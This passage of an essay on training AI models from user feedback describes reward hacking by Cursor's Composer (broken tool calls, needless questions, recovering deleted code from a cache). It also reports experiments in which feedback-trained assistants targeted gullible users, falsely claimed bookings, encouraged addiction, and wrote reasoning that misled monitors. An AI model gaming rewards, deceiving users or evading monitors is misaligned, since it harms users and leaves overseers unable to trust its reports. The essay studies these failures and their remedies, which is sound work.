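Programmers' behaviour is easier to interpret, since they usually want code that works rather than a longer conversation. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company behind the coding tool Cursor trains its model, Composer, on live use. The company collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' sessions, turns their responses into rewards and updates the model's weights. If the new version passes a set of tests, the company releases it. The cycle takes about five hours.

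The speed keeps the training data relevant, because the users were responding to nearly the same model that the company is about to update. Data from an older version would show which of that version's behaviors worked, but the current model may no longer have them. Nie and colleagues found evidence for this at Meta, where training on prompts from conversations with the latest model, instead of earlier ones, increased the amount of use by 10.6%.

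In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, Cursor's method increased the persistence of the model's edits in users' code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. These gains are modest, but a company that releases several versions a day could accumulate many of them. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. Response times also fell by 10.3%, and faster answers may have made users less likely to complain.

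A kept edit is better evidence of quality than a heart, since programmers can test code, but people also keep edits they haven't read.

### Two ways that Composer avoided low rewards

Composer twice learned during live training to avoid a low reward without doing better work. The first case involved tool calls, the commands a model issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer began to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures never counted.

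Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores −1 and a broken call, which is discarded, scores 0. If Composer has a 20% chance of success, a real attempt scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so a broken call is the better choice. The same is true whenever the chance of success is below one half. Cursor corrected this by counting broken calls as failures. If they also score −1, any attempt with some chance of success scores higher on average.

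In the second case, Composer learned to ask the user a clarifying question when an edit was risky, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants such questions when a request is unclear, but the reward didn't penalize asking too many. The rate of editing would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't intervened. The company noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stop it, though it doesn't say what the change was.

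This kind of avoidance can raise the percentage of edits that users keep. If users keep 90% of the edits for 80 easy requests and 40% of those for 20 hard ones, they keep 80 edits out of 100. If the model instead answers every hard request with a question, they keep 72 out of 80. The percentage rises from 80% to 90%, but users have eight fewer useful edits. Cursor's 2.28% would therefore be easier to interpret alongside the number of edits in each group.

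### Whether real users make cheating harder

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training gives a model more to exploit but makes cheating harder to sustain. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to finish and will object, so each attempted hack in effect becomes a bug report. The researchers add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must improve the model.

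That last step is true by definition, but the two hacks occurred because the reward did not capture what users wanted. Broken calls and needless questions may well have irritated users, but that could not correct the model while Cursor was discarding the examples with broken calls and not penalizing the questions. Cursor discovered the second problem by monitoring the editing rate.

Monitoring can also catch cheating on artificial tasks. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* reports that the company used 25 times as many of these tasks for that model as for Composer 2. In some of them, Cursor deletes a feature from a working program and the model has to rebuild it. *Cursor’s Composer 2.5 Brings Smarter, More Reliable AI Coding Agents* reports that the model once recovered a deleted function's definition from a leftover cache, and once decompiled a program to reconstruct the missing part. Cursor found both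 cases with monitoring tools, without involving users.

The argument is more convincing for faults that users can see and dislike. A programmer will undo an edit that fails tests, even if it would have scored well on a benchmark with a loophole. User feedback offers little protection against insecure code that seems to work, and less against flattery, which users may reward. On a companion app, the user may have no task to finish.

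Even for programming, feedback is likely to become slower. Composer usually gets a response within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect future models to work alone for several hours at a time. Users will then judge finished work, which should make each judgment clearer. But they will make fewer judgments, and each will cover many more decisions, as a return visit does.

### What people click on and what they say they want

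Social media companies have trained recommender systems on behaviour for much longer. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. One was the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm, which predicted actions such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet for two minutes. The other was the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

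The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much tweets normally vary), and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Participants liked the algorithm's choices slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Engagement was therefore a weak guide to what people said they wanted, and a misleading one for political tweets.

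Milli and colleagues then re-ranked the same tweets by participants' stated preferences. This made the selection less angry and less partisan, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. Asking people what they want can thus make a selection more agreeable but also more one-sided, which resembles the problem with thumbs-up. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so a real site might find better ones.

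Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain mathematically how engagement can differ from benefit. They compare a website to a host who refills a bowl of crisps because guests have emptied it. The guests may have loved the crisps, or they may have hoped someone would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

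In the model, each person has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and only the reflective side's preferences count as a benefit. The person looks at one item after another. After each, there is a probability q that the reflective side still wants more. There is also a probability p that the item hooks the impulsive side, in which case the person carries on regardless. Each wanted item is worth v on average, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. The expected length of a visit, T, and its net benefit, S, are

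T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the part of the visit the person wants, and the second covers the time after they would rather have left. If S would be negative, the person does not visit. The table sets v at 2 and W at 1.

| Content | p | q | Items per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| More tempting | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
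| More interesting | 0 | 0.875 | 8 | 8 |
| Too tempting | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Visits grew from five items to eight in both the second and third rows, but one change cut the benefit by more than half and the other increased it. A site that recorded only visit length could not distinguish the two changes. If the site continued making its content more tempting, visits would keep getting longer until users suddenly quit.

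Tempting content isn't always bad in the model. If raising p from 0 to 0.5 also raised v from 2 to 2.4, the net benefit would increase from 5 to 6. Whether the net benefit rises or falls depends on what else changes with p, and the site's records of visit length don't show that.

The Chai results fit this loosely, because if some of the extra messages were unwanted, the reward that lengthened conversations most would do least for retention. But retention still rose, so most users were evidently not ready to quit. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that people can judge their average benefit from a site and leave when it turns negative, which may be too optimistic for someone emotionally attached to a chatbot.

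### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Goodbyes are useful for studying this conflict because the user has just said what they want. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six companion apps respond to them. A language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the app's chatbot and then said it was leaving. The researchers repeated this 200 times per app and looked for emotional pressure in the replies, such as guilt, neediness or a hint of something the user would miss.

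Such replies made up 59% of the total on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced none.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the pressure works by having 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave a randomly chosen reply, and participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

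| Reply to the goodbye | Average further time | Average further messages | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

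All five kinds of pressure kept people longer. Statistical analysis pointed to curiosity about the hint and anger at some of the other replies as the reasons, rather than enjoyment. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued, and in three-quarters of them the participant repeated that they wanted to go. Many were just being polite. One person answered the pretended grab with "Are you threatening me?"

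Chai's simplest rule, with K set to 1, would have labelled the grab as engaging because of that response. A reward model trained on whether people reply cannot distinguish alarm from interest unless it also learns from what they write. Training on retention would eventually penalize the crudest tactics if people who say they intend to quit actually do. It might not penalize the hint, which kept people in the conversation longest and left them no more inclined to quit than a neutral goodbye did.

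Part of the effect may come from ordinary conversation rather than manipulation, because "I want to say one more thing" invites a response and a neutral goodbye does not. A harmless question might also have kept people talking for a minute, but the experiment did not include one.

The survey of apps doesn't show how the chatbots came to behave this way. Companies may have designed the replies or trained the models on engagement, but models also imitate clingy characters from fiction. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to randomly selected popular characters, and a possessive character may be popular because people like the drama. Of the five apps that used such tactics, Chai used them least often, and its researchers had published a method for rewarding longer conversations.

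A length reward would probably teach an assistant to avoid saying goodbye. Under Chai's rule, the last messages in a conversation always count as failures, and a gracious farewell is nearly always among them. The reward model would therefore learn to score farewells low and anything that delays them higher. Training on hearts had the opposite effect at Meta AI, where users often left hearts as they said goodbye and the assistant learned to say goodbye too often. In both cases, the cause would be the timing of users' actions rather than what they want from a goodbye. Irvine and colleagues did not report how their chatbot handled farewells, so the effect of the length reward remains a prediction.

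### Heavy use and loneliness

Longer use is a greater concern if it harms people. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial in which the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI examined whether longer use causes harm. The 981 participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

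People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end of the study, socialized less with other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. These links held after the researchers controlled for people's initial scores. But the researchers didn't assign participants to light or heavy use, so the correlation can't show that more time with a chatbot makes people lonelier. Someone who broke up with a partner in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result.

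The researchers did assign the type of chatbot at random, and those results suggest that a more engaging product is not necessarily worse for people. Participants given the expressive voice used the chatbot for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for those given text. For the same amount of use, the voice group was less lonely and less dependent than the text group, though the advantage shrank among the heaviest users. Comparing people with equal use loses some of the benefit of random assignment, because the voice itself affected how long they talked.

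Participants as a whole became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and socialized slightly less. Fang and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, so either change could have come from the season or the holidays. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) did include a comparison group in a week-long study. People felt less lonely after each daily session with a companion, and on most days they were less lonely than the comparison group. Loneliness fell in that group too, so a before-and-after comparison alone would have exaggerated the benefit. People who feel better after a session could also still become dependent over a longer period.

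Chat logs from people who came to harm raise the same problem of cause. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. The romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to turn romantic. In either case, a reward model trained on conversation length would score romantic messages highly because long conversations follow them, and training would then produce more of them.

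Averages can also hide the people most affected. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), a companion study of more than three million conversations, found that a small number of users had a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges. A change that made those few people much more dependent might barely alter the average across all users.

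## How a model can learn to exploit a few users

Training on feedback can produce an assistant that behaves badly only with the few users who reward it for doing so. Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed this in a controlled experiment in *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). Other language models played the users, so the researchers could decide what each kind of user would reward without putting anyone at risk. They call a user "gameable" if an assistant can win that user's approval by behaving harmfully.

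### The training loop

The experiment started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with eight billion weights that already had safety training. Before the experiment, it behaved well in nearly all of the conversations. Training then repeated four steps.

1. The assistant held thousands of conversations with simulated users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written about 128,000 openings for these, and no run used the same opening twice.
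2. Another language model took the user's point of view and rated the assistant's replies from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers labelled the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, and left out the rest.
4. They trained the assistant towards the thumbs-up replies and away from the thumbs-down ones. The updated assistant then started the next round.

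They updated the model with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which can learn from thumbs ratings because it doesn't need comparisons between two answers. A simpler method that trained only on the best conversations gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably, so the findings don't depend on one algorithm. Cursor's live training follows much the same cycle with real users.

### Four kinds of conversation

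At first, every simulated user was gameable.

| Setting | The user's situation | What earned high ratings | What the assistant learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to give in to a problem such as gambling, drug use or violence | Support for giving in | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | Wants a flight, hotel, table or event ticket, but the booking tool always fails | Apparent success | Claim success, ignore the error or talk the user out of booking |
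| Advice on actions | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after trying it | Leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals their views | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In one conversation, a user wanted to book a restaurant table for an anniversary. The reservation system returned an error with an instruction not to give false information. The trained assistant replied that it had booked a table for two on Friday 13 September at 7:30 pm. In a therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction was thinking of taking medicine from work to sell. The assistant called the plan clever and explained how to keep colleagues from noticing.

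Unlike the other settings, booking doesn't require a gullible user. Users couldn't see the tool's error message, so even a careful person might have pressed thumbs-up and found out about the problem only at the restaurant.

Bad habits also spread between settings. An assistant that had trained only on advice about actions consistently lied about bookings too.

### When only 2% of users reward harm

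Not everyone who talks to a chatbot about an addiction wants encouragement to continue, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. The assistant could read notes about each user, similar to the memory some chatbots keep. The notes on gameable users, who rewarded harmful replies, suggested that they were gullible or relied too heavily on the chatbot. The other users rewarded appropriate replies, and their notes suggested that they were independent.

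Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to give them harmful replies while behaving appropriately with the vast majority. The researchers illustrate this with two versions of Mateo, a restaurant owner who has been shouting at his staff and family and asks for help. Both send the same message, and the notes differ only in Mateo's character traits. The first Mateo was open to feedback, and the assistant praised him for admitting the harm and offered to explore its causes. When Mateo instead thought the chatbot was infallible, it told him that his staff and family were weak and that his wife should be more submissive.

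A model earns the most reward by treating the two groups differently. Suppose a harmful reply earns one point more than a good reply with a gameable user and one point less with anybody else. Giving harmful replies to everyone would lower the average reward per user by 0.96 points, while giving them only to the gameable 2% would raise it by 0.02. That gain is tiny, but it doesn't reduce the reward from other users, so nothing in the feedback discourages it.

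The share of users who were gameable made almost no difference to how harmfully the assistant treated them. In a post about the work, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the team suggests that the number of conversations with gameable users matters more than their share. Similarly, a model can learn to talk about Paris even if less than 5% of its training text is about Paris.

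The selection of conversations may also have given gameable users extra influence. If the researchers chose the best sixteenth (6.25%) of conversations from all users together, a group that made up 2% of conversations could supply up to 32% of those labelled thumbs-up. A company that trained only on its most enthusiastic ratings could increase a small group's influence in the same way.

### Why averages and standard tests miss it

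Suppose an assistant has 10,000 conversations about personal problems, 200 of them with gameable users, and every user rates the reply. The numbers below are invented, but the pattern follows the experiment.

| | Gameable users (200) | Other users (9,800) | All users (10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies before training | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful replies after training | 90% | 0% | 1.8% |
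| Thumbs-up before training | 50% | 80% | 79.4% |
| Thumbs-up after training | 95% | 80% | 80.3% |

The company would see its approval rate rise by almost a percentage point, which looks like a modest success. An employee who read 50 random conversations would have a 40% chance of finding no harmful reply. Even if the company correctly found that 1.8% of conversations contained one, the figure would be misleading, because it could suggest that every user faces a small risk when a few users actually receive harmful advice nearly every time.

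Williams and colleagues also gave their trained assistants three standard tests, on which higher scores are worse. The first measures how much a user's stated opinion changes the assistant's accuracy on quiz questions. The second measures whether its comments on a piece of work become more positive when, for example, the user claims to like it. The third measures how often it completes a sentence offensively.

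| Assistant | Sycophantic answers | Sycophantic comments | Offensive text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Advice on actions | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

On the tests, the assistant that lied about bookings scored exactly as it had before training, and the one that targeted 2% of its users scored slightly better. The tests contained no failed bookings and no notes about a gullible user, so nothing would have prompted the harmful behaviour. The researchers compare the behaviour to a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular cue. Attackers usually plant backdoors, but this behaviour came from ordinary training.

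Targeting may still be detectable despite these scores, because the tests did not include gameable users' profiles. A reader of the team's post asked whether adding those profiles would reveal the harm. The team replied that a company could probably afford to run such tests regularly on every user's stored memory, and that they would catch some of the harmful behaviour but probably not all. The researchers easily found the difference between the two groups, but they already knew which users to compare.

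### Safety data and an AI filter

The researchers tried two ways to prevent the harm. First, they mixed examples of harmless behaviour from two public datasets into every round of training. This reduced harm slightly in some settings but did little in therapy conversations, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. The examples did improve the test results. The therapy assistant trained with them scored 0.06, 0.24 and 0.04 on the three tests, better than the original model. But it still encouraged users' harmful behaviour, so a company relying on those scores would have wrongly concluded that the remedy worked.

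The second remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, filter out harmful conversations before the assistant could learn from them. The researchers tried filtering with a general question about harm, a set of written principles, and a five-point scale with a strict cut-off. They also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every case, and it failed in two ways.

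The filter caught most of the harmful replies in therapy and political conversations. But among the mild replies it let through, the more indulgent ones still tended to get higher ratings. The assistant apparently learned that more indulgence was better, and became much more indulgent than anything in its training examples. By the end, the filter was rejecting nearly all therapy conversations. A company would surely notice that. But if only 2% of users were gameable, the rejection rate might settle at around 2%, which is much easier to overlook.

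In booking and advice on actions, the filter missed subtler manipulation. It stopped the assistant from claiming false successes, but the assistant began to discourage people from booking. One user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival but worried about reading subtitles. The assistant hid a booking error, agreed that subtitles could be tiring, and suggested trying a shorter film first. The researchers had told the filter that users couldn't see errors and that hiding them was deceptive, but this made little difference.

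In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the experiment, Carroll compares this to a game of "whack a mole". After developers block one form of manipulation, the reward for manipulation remains, so another form may appear that is harder to detect. A more capable filter might have recognised the discouragement about subtitles, but it would not necessarily have solved the problem in therapy talk, where the assistant learned harmful behaviour from conversations that the filter had reasonably judged harmless.

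Reading the assistant's reasoning was not a reliable check either. When the researchers asked trained assistants to reason in writing before replying, the assistants occasionally described exploiting a user's weakness. Far more often, they argued that the harmful advice was good for the user. In one test, the prompt stated that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die from taking methamphetamine. The assistant concluded in its reasoning that "the doctors are wrong, and I am right". Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, later trained the same Llama model in a similar loop. They found that its reasoning could mislead a small monitoring model into approving answers it rejected when it saw them alone.

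### How much the experiment says about real users

Williams and colleagues wrote the users' preferences themselves, so the experiment can't show how often real people reward harmful replies. Some conditions were also unrealistic. The booking tool never worked, and people who took harmful advice always enjoyed the immediate results. The researchers accept these points and say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how common it is.

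Their main reply is that the result requires only a small fraction of real users to give such feedback. People may like validation, rate advice before its consequences appear, or fail to see what the assistant did. A few may reward harmful behaviour on purpose. The reply makes a fairly convincing case that such users exist, especially since real users gave Claude more thumbs-up than average in potentially disempowering conversations, but a less convincing case that an assistant could recognise them.

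In the main experiment, the notes practically identified the gameable users, so Williams and colleagues ran further tests in which half of the users were gameable but the notes did not describe them as gullible.

- When gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the assistant learned whom to target even faster. The word "gullible" may have made it more cautious at first.
- When there were no notes and only subtle differences in the opening messages, the assistant had difficulty after one message but not after two.
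- When the openings were identical, it had to rely on the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

These tests show that an assistant can find its own cues, but not that it would if only 2% of users were gameable. With the same points as in the earlier example, a harmful reply is worthwhile only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. If half of users are gameable, any cue that is more common among them than among other users is enough. If only 2% are, the cue has to be more than 49 times as common among them. A note that someone believes everything the chatbot tells them might be enough, but a slightly defensive tone probably wouldn't. Williams and colleagues also expect that when the assistant is unsure whom it is talking to, the results will depend on how common gameable users are.

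Real vulnerability may not be a stable trait either. An audience member at Carroll's talk pointed out that a hungry person is more likely to say yes to bacon. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) supports this idea, finding that users' compliance varied with the wording of similar requests and that appeals to authority and emotion had the strongest effects. Some effects were still present a week later. If vulnerability depends on the situation, a fixed profile would predict it less well, but more people could become targets when they are temporarily vulnerable.

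Another limitation is that the model has only eight billion weights, which is small for an assistant. Harmful behaviour also emerged when the team trained three of Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion weights. The researchers expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective. A larger model would probably be better at noticing who is vulnerable, but its earlier safety training might be harder to undo.

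Real ratings are also scarce, but that offers limited protection. Suppose a service sends 100 million answers a week and users rate 0.1% of them, about the rate at which Meta AI's users leave hearts. If 5% of the ratings concern personal problems and 2% of those come from gameable users, it collects 100 such ratings a week. A round of 5,000 simulated therapy conversations would have included the same number of gameable users. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that even a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users could spread false information through a model's answers to everyone.

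A stronger objection is that companies rarely train on users' approval alone. The assistants Meta trained on heart reactions, for example, also had rewards for helpfulness and safety. In the simulation, approval was the only reward, except in the tests that added safety data or a filter. A safety reward that penalized harmful replies to any user could outweigh the small gain from targeting a few, if it detected the harm. The filter's failures suggest that such a reward would work better against open encouragement of drug use than against a nudge not to make a booking.

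Studies of real people have tested parts of this process. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead paid annotators about factual and programming questions. Annotators should be harder to target individually than users, because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate it and can only exploit weaknesses that many people share. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) studied participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, covering public policy, finance and health. It measured whether models manipulated people and what effect this had, but not whether training on ratings caused the manipulation.

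Williams and colleagues also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on platforms known to optimize for user feedback, including Chai. They think Chai's rewards for engagement could have contributed. That is possible, but the cases don't show that the rewards were responsible, because companion apps also attract lonely people and let chatbots play extreme characters.

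### How this differs from steering by badges

A minority of users can also produce most of a badge's average effect, since only about a fifth of those who won Stack Overflow's Electorate badge responded strongly to it. But the site offered everyone the same badge on the same terms, and only the contributors' behaviour differed.

In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the gameable users kept rewarding what they had always liked, and training changed how the assistant treated them. A user like the second Mateo can't know that the assistant gives other people better advice, and the user's approval helps keep the bad advice coming.

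The two effects also leave different evidence. Hoernle and colleagues could identify people who responded to a badge by looking at changes in how each person voted. A gameable user's ratings might look normal, so a company would have to compare how the assistant replied to different people who asked for the same help.

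## Ways to use feedback without being ruled by it

Companies and websites can keep collecting ratings while limiting what they control. They can change how much a rating counts, when they ask for it, and whether it affects a reward or only helps staff find faults. They can also decide which warnings should stop a release even when users are pleased.

### Choosing where to put a badge

A website that wants more votes could reward voting, but it might then get fewer answers. Anderson and colleagues suggest that designers first decide what mix of activities they want, then look for the badge thresholds that bring contributors closest to it. They explored this "badge placement problem" by running their mathematical model with many settings.

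The best threshold for a badge rose with the share of activity that contributors normally devoted to the rewarded task, from 75 actions at 5% to 90 at 45%. Making a badge more valuable increased its effect, but by less each time. Badges also changed behaviour less among people who were likely to stay on the site longer.

Designers couldn't get every mix of activity they might want. In one simulation with two badges, some badge placements led contributors to spend 5% of their actions on one activity and 70% on another, and others led to 15% and 50%, but none produced 10% and 60%. A site could reach that mix on average by using one placement for half its contributors and another for the rest, though people might resent playing by different rules.

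A designer applying these results to a real site would need to know how much contributors value a badge, and many don't seem to value it at all. The model also doesn't account for quality. On Stack Overflow, Anderson and colleagues found that people's votes on questions were significantly more positive before they earned the Electorate badge than after. Some may have been upvoting posts to reach the threshold, so even a well-placed badge can make votes less informative.

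### Weights, caps and constraints

Developers have more control over an assistant's reward than a website has over the value of a badge. The simplest precaution is to give users' approval a small weight in that reward. Meta's moderate assistant, for example, lost much less helpfulness than the one trained with three times the weight on predicted hearts. But a small weight may not be enough if a model learns to produce answers with extremely high approval scores.

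Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a business plan, and the assistant could give any of four answers. A reward model gives each answer an approval score, which has no upper limit.

| Answer | Accuracy | Approval | Total, 10% on approval | Total, 30% on approval | Total, 30% on approval, capped at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.95 | 0.40 | **0.90** | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Frank but kind | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.87 | **0.81** | **0.81** |
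| Flattering | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Effusive | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.65 | **0.95** | 0.53 |

When approval has a weight of 10%, the blunt answer wins and approval doesn't change the result. At 30%, the frank but kind answer beats the blunt one, as the developers presumably wanted, but the effusive answer beats both. Going back to 10% only postpones the problem, because an effusive answer would win there too if its approval score rose above about 4.5.

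A cap solves this by treating any approval score above 0.6 as 0.6. The assistant still gets credit for being kind but no extra credit for being effusive. But the developers have to choose the cap well. With a cap of 0.3, all four answers would get the same credit for approval, and the blunt one would win again.

The developers might instead treat accuracy as a constraint, rejecting any answer that scores below 0.85 and rewarding the most popular of the rest. The frank but kind answer then wins, however popular the effusive one is. In a weighted sum, by contrast, enough extra approval can always make up for lost accuracy.

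In practice, developers often enforce a constraint by adjusting a weight during training. The assistant's reward is approval plus λ times accuracy, and after each round they update λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (c − A))

Here c is the minimum accuracy, A is the assistant's average accuracy, and η sets how fast the weight λ changes. If c is 0.85, A is 0.80 and η is 2, λ rises by 0.1. It keeps rising until the assistant's accuracy reaches the minimum, whereas a fixed weight stays the same however inaccurate the answers become.

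This method constrains only the average, so it can allow harm to a minority of users. An assistant could give one user in eight the effusive answer and everyone else the frank but kind one, and its average accuracy would be exactly 0.85. Of all the mixtures of the four answers that satisfy the constraint, this one also gets the most approval. Developers who want to protect each user have to apply the minimum to every answer, or at least to every group of users.

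Caps and constraints also depend on measuring accuracy well. If a checker mistakenly scores the flattering answer 0.86, that answer passes and then wins on approval. The filters in Williams and colleagues' experiment failed similarly, because the assistant learned whatever manipulation they let through. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only when an answer is already helpful. This is also a constraint, and it would depend on the accuracy of the helpfulness score.

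### Asking after the consequences

Another remedy is to ask for the rating later. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and none of those on sale has it. A suitable television is worth 1 to the shopper, an unsuitable one −1, and no purchase 0. If a chatbot falsely says that one of the televisions is 8K and the shopper is 90% convinced, buying it seems worth 0.8. A truthful answer leads to no purchase, so a shopper who rates the chat immediately will prefer the lie. Once the television arrives, the shopper can see that the purchase was worth −1, so a rating given then will favor the truthful answer.

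*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method based on this difference. An immediate rating depends on users' beliefs, which the chatbot can influence during the conversation, while a hindsight rating depends on what happened afterward. Waiting for real purchases would be slow and exposing people to bad advice would be unethical, so the researchers had a language model simulate the outcome before giving its rating.

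The researchers trained small Llama models to advise on shopping, restaurants and university courses. In each conversation, the chatbot could see a table of three options, each with a cost and eight features, while the simulated user had to ask about them. A larger Llama model played the user. It made a choice and compared pairs of conversations, either immediately or after learning how the choice had turned out. Each type of adviser was trained on 10,000 of these comparisons.

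With immediate ratings, user satisfaction rose throughout the shopping chatbot's training, but the real value of users' choices fell below zero. The chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction and real value rose together, even when the simulated user learned only part of the outcome.

Liang and colleagues then tested two shopping chatbots on 200 people, who had to find a product that met a stated requirement. Participants rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could return the item. Buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

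| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a company that looked only at those would have seen no reason to prefer the honest adviser. For the adviser trained on immediate ratings, those ratings did not correlate significantly with the value of what people chose.

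The scoring had no penalty for buying nothing, and people who bought nothing received no further information. An adviser that talked everyone out of buying would therefore have scored 0 and caused little visible regret. The hindsight-trained adviser scored above 0, so it must have helped people find suitable products. But training on hindsight could reward needless caution in other settings.

Consequences were also easy to simulate in the shop because the right answer was in a table, and no such table exists for whether to leave a job. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulator needn't encourage deception, because it makes its predictions without access to what the chatbot told the user. That removes the reward for misleading people, but a simulator that overestimated how well resignations turn out would still train the assistant to recommend them. The researchers acknowledge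 that situations with many stages will need more elaborate simulations.

A company could ask real users instead, but it would have to wait. Cursor's training cycle takes about five hours, so if it asked programmers after 30 days what they thought of the advice, it could have trained 144 newer versions by the time they replied. Many users also wouldn't reply, especially those who regretted the advice, because they may have stopped using the product. If 30% of satisfied users but only 10% of dissatisfied users answered, the company would measure 92% satisfaction when the true rate was 80%.

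Ratings collected later are probably most useful where an outcome arrives soon and is easy to recognise. For example, a user can say the day after a restaurant booking whether the restaurant had a table for them. They help less with false beliefs, because people may never discover that what they came to believe was false.

### Complaints as a way to find faults

A company can also keep ratings out of the reward and use them to choose which conversations its staff read. If several users press thumbs-down because the assistant invented a programming function, a reviewer can confirm the mistake and write a test that checks whether the functions the assistant uses exist. The company then trains or judges later versions on that test. If a user complains about a correct answer because it was unwelcome, the reviewer can discard the complaint, which a reward model can't do reliably.

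The evidence for this approach comes mostly from companies' own experience rather than controlled comparisons. OpenAI has found that real use reveals subtle problems, such as changes in tone, that its tests miss. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists public complaints about its models' behaviour among the usual reasons for revising the Model Spec, the company's published description of how it wants its models to behave.

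Ratings may also stay more informative if nothing depends on them. On the freelance marketplace that Filippas and colleagues studied, private ratings began to rise as soon as the site started publishing their averages.

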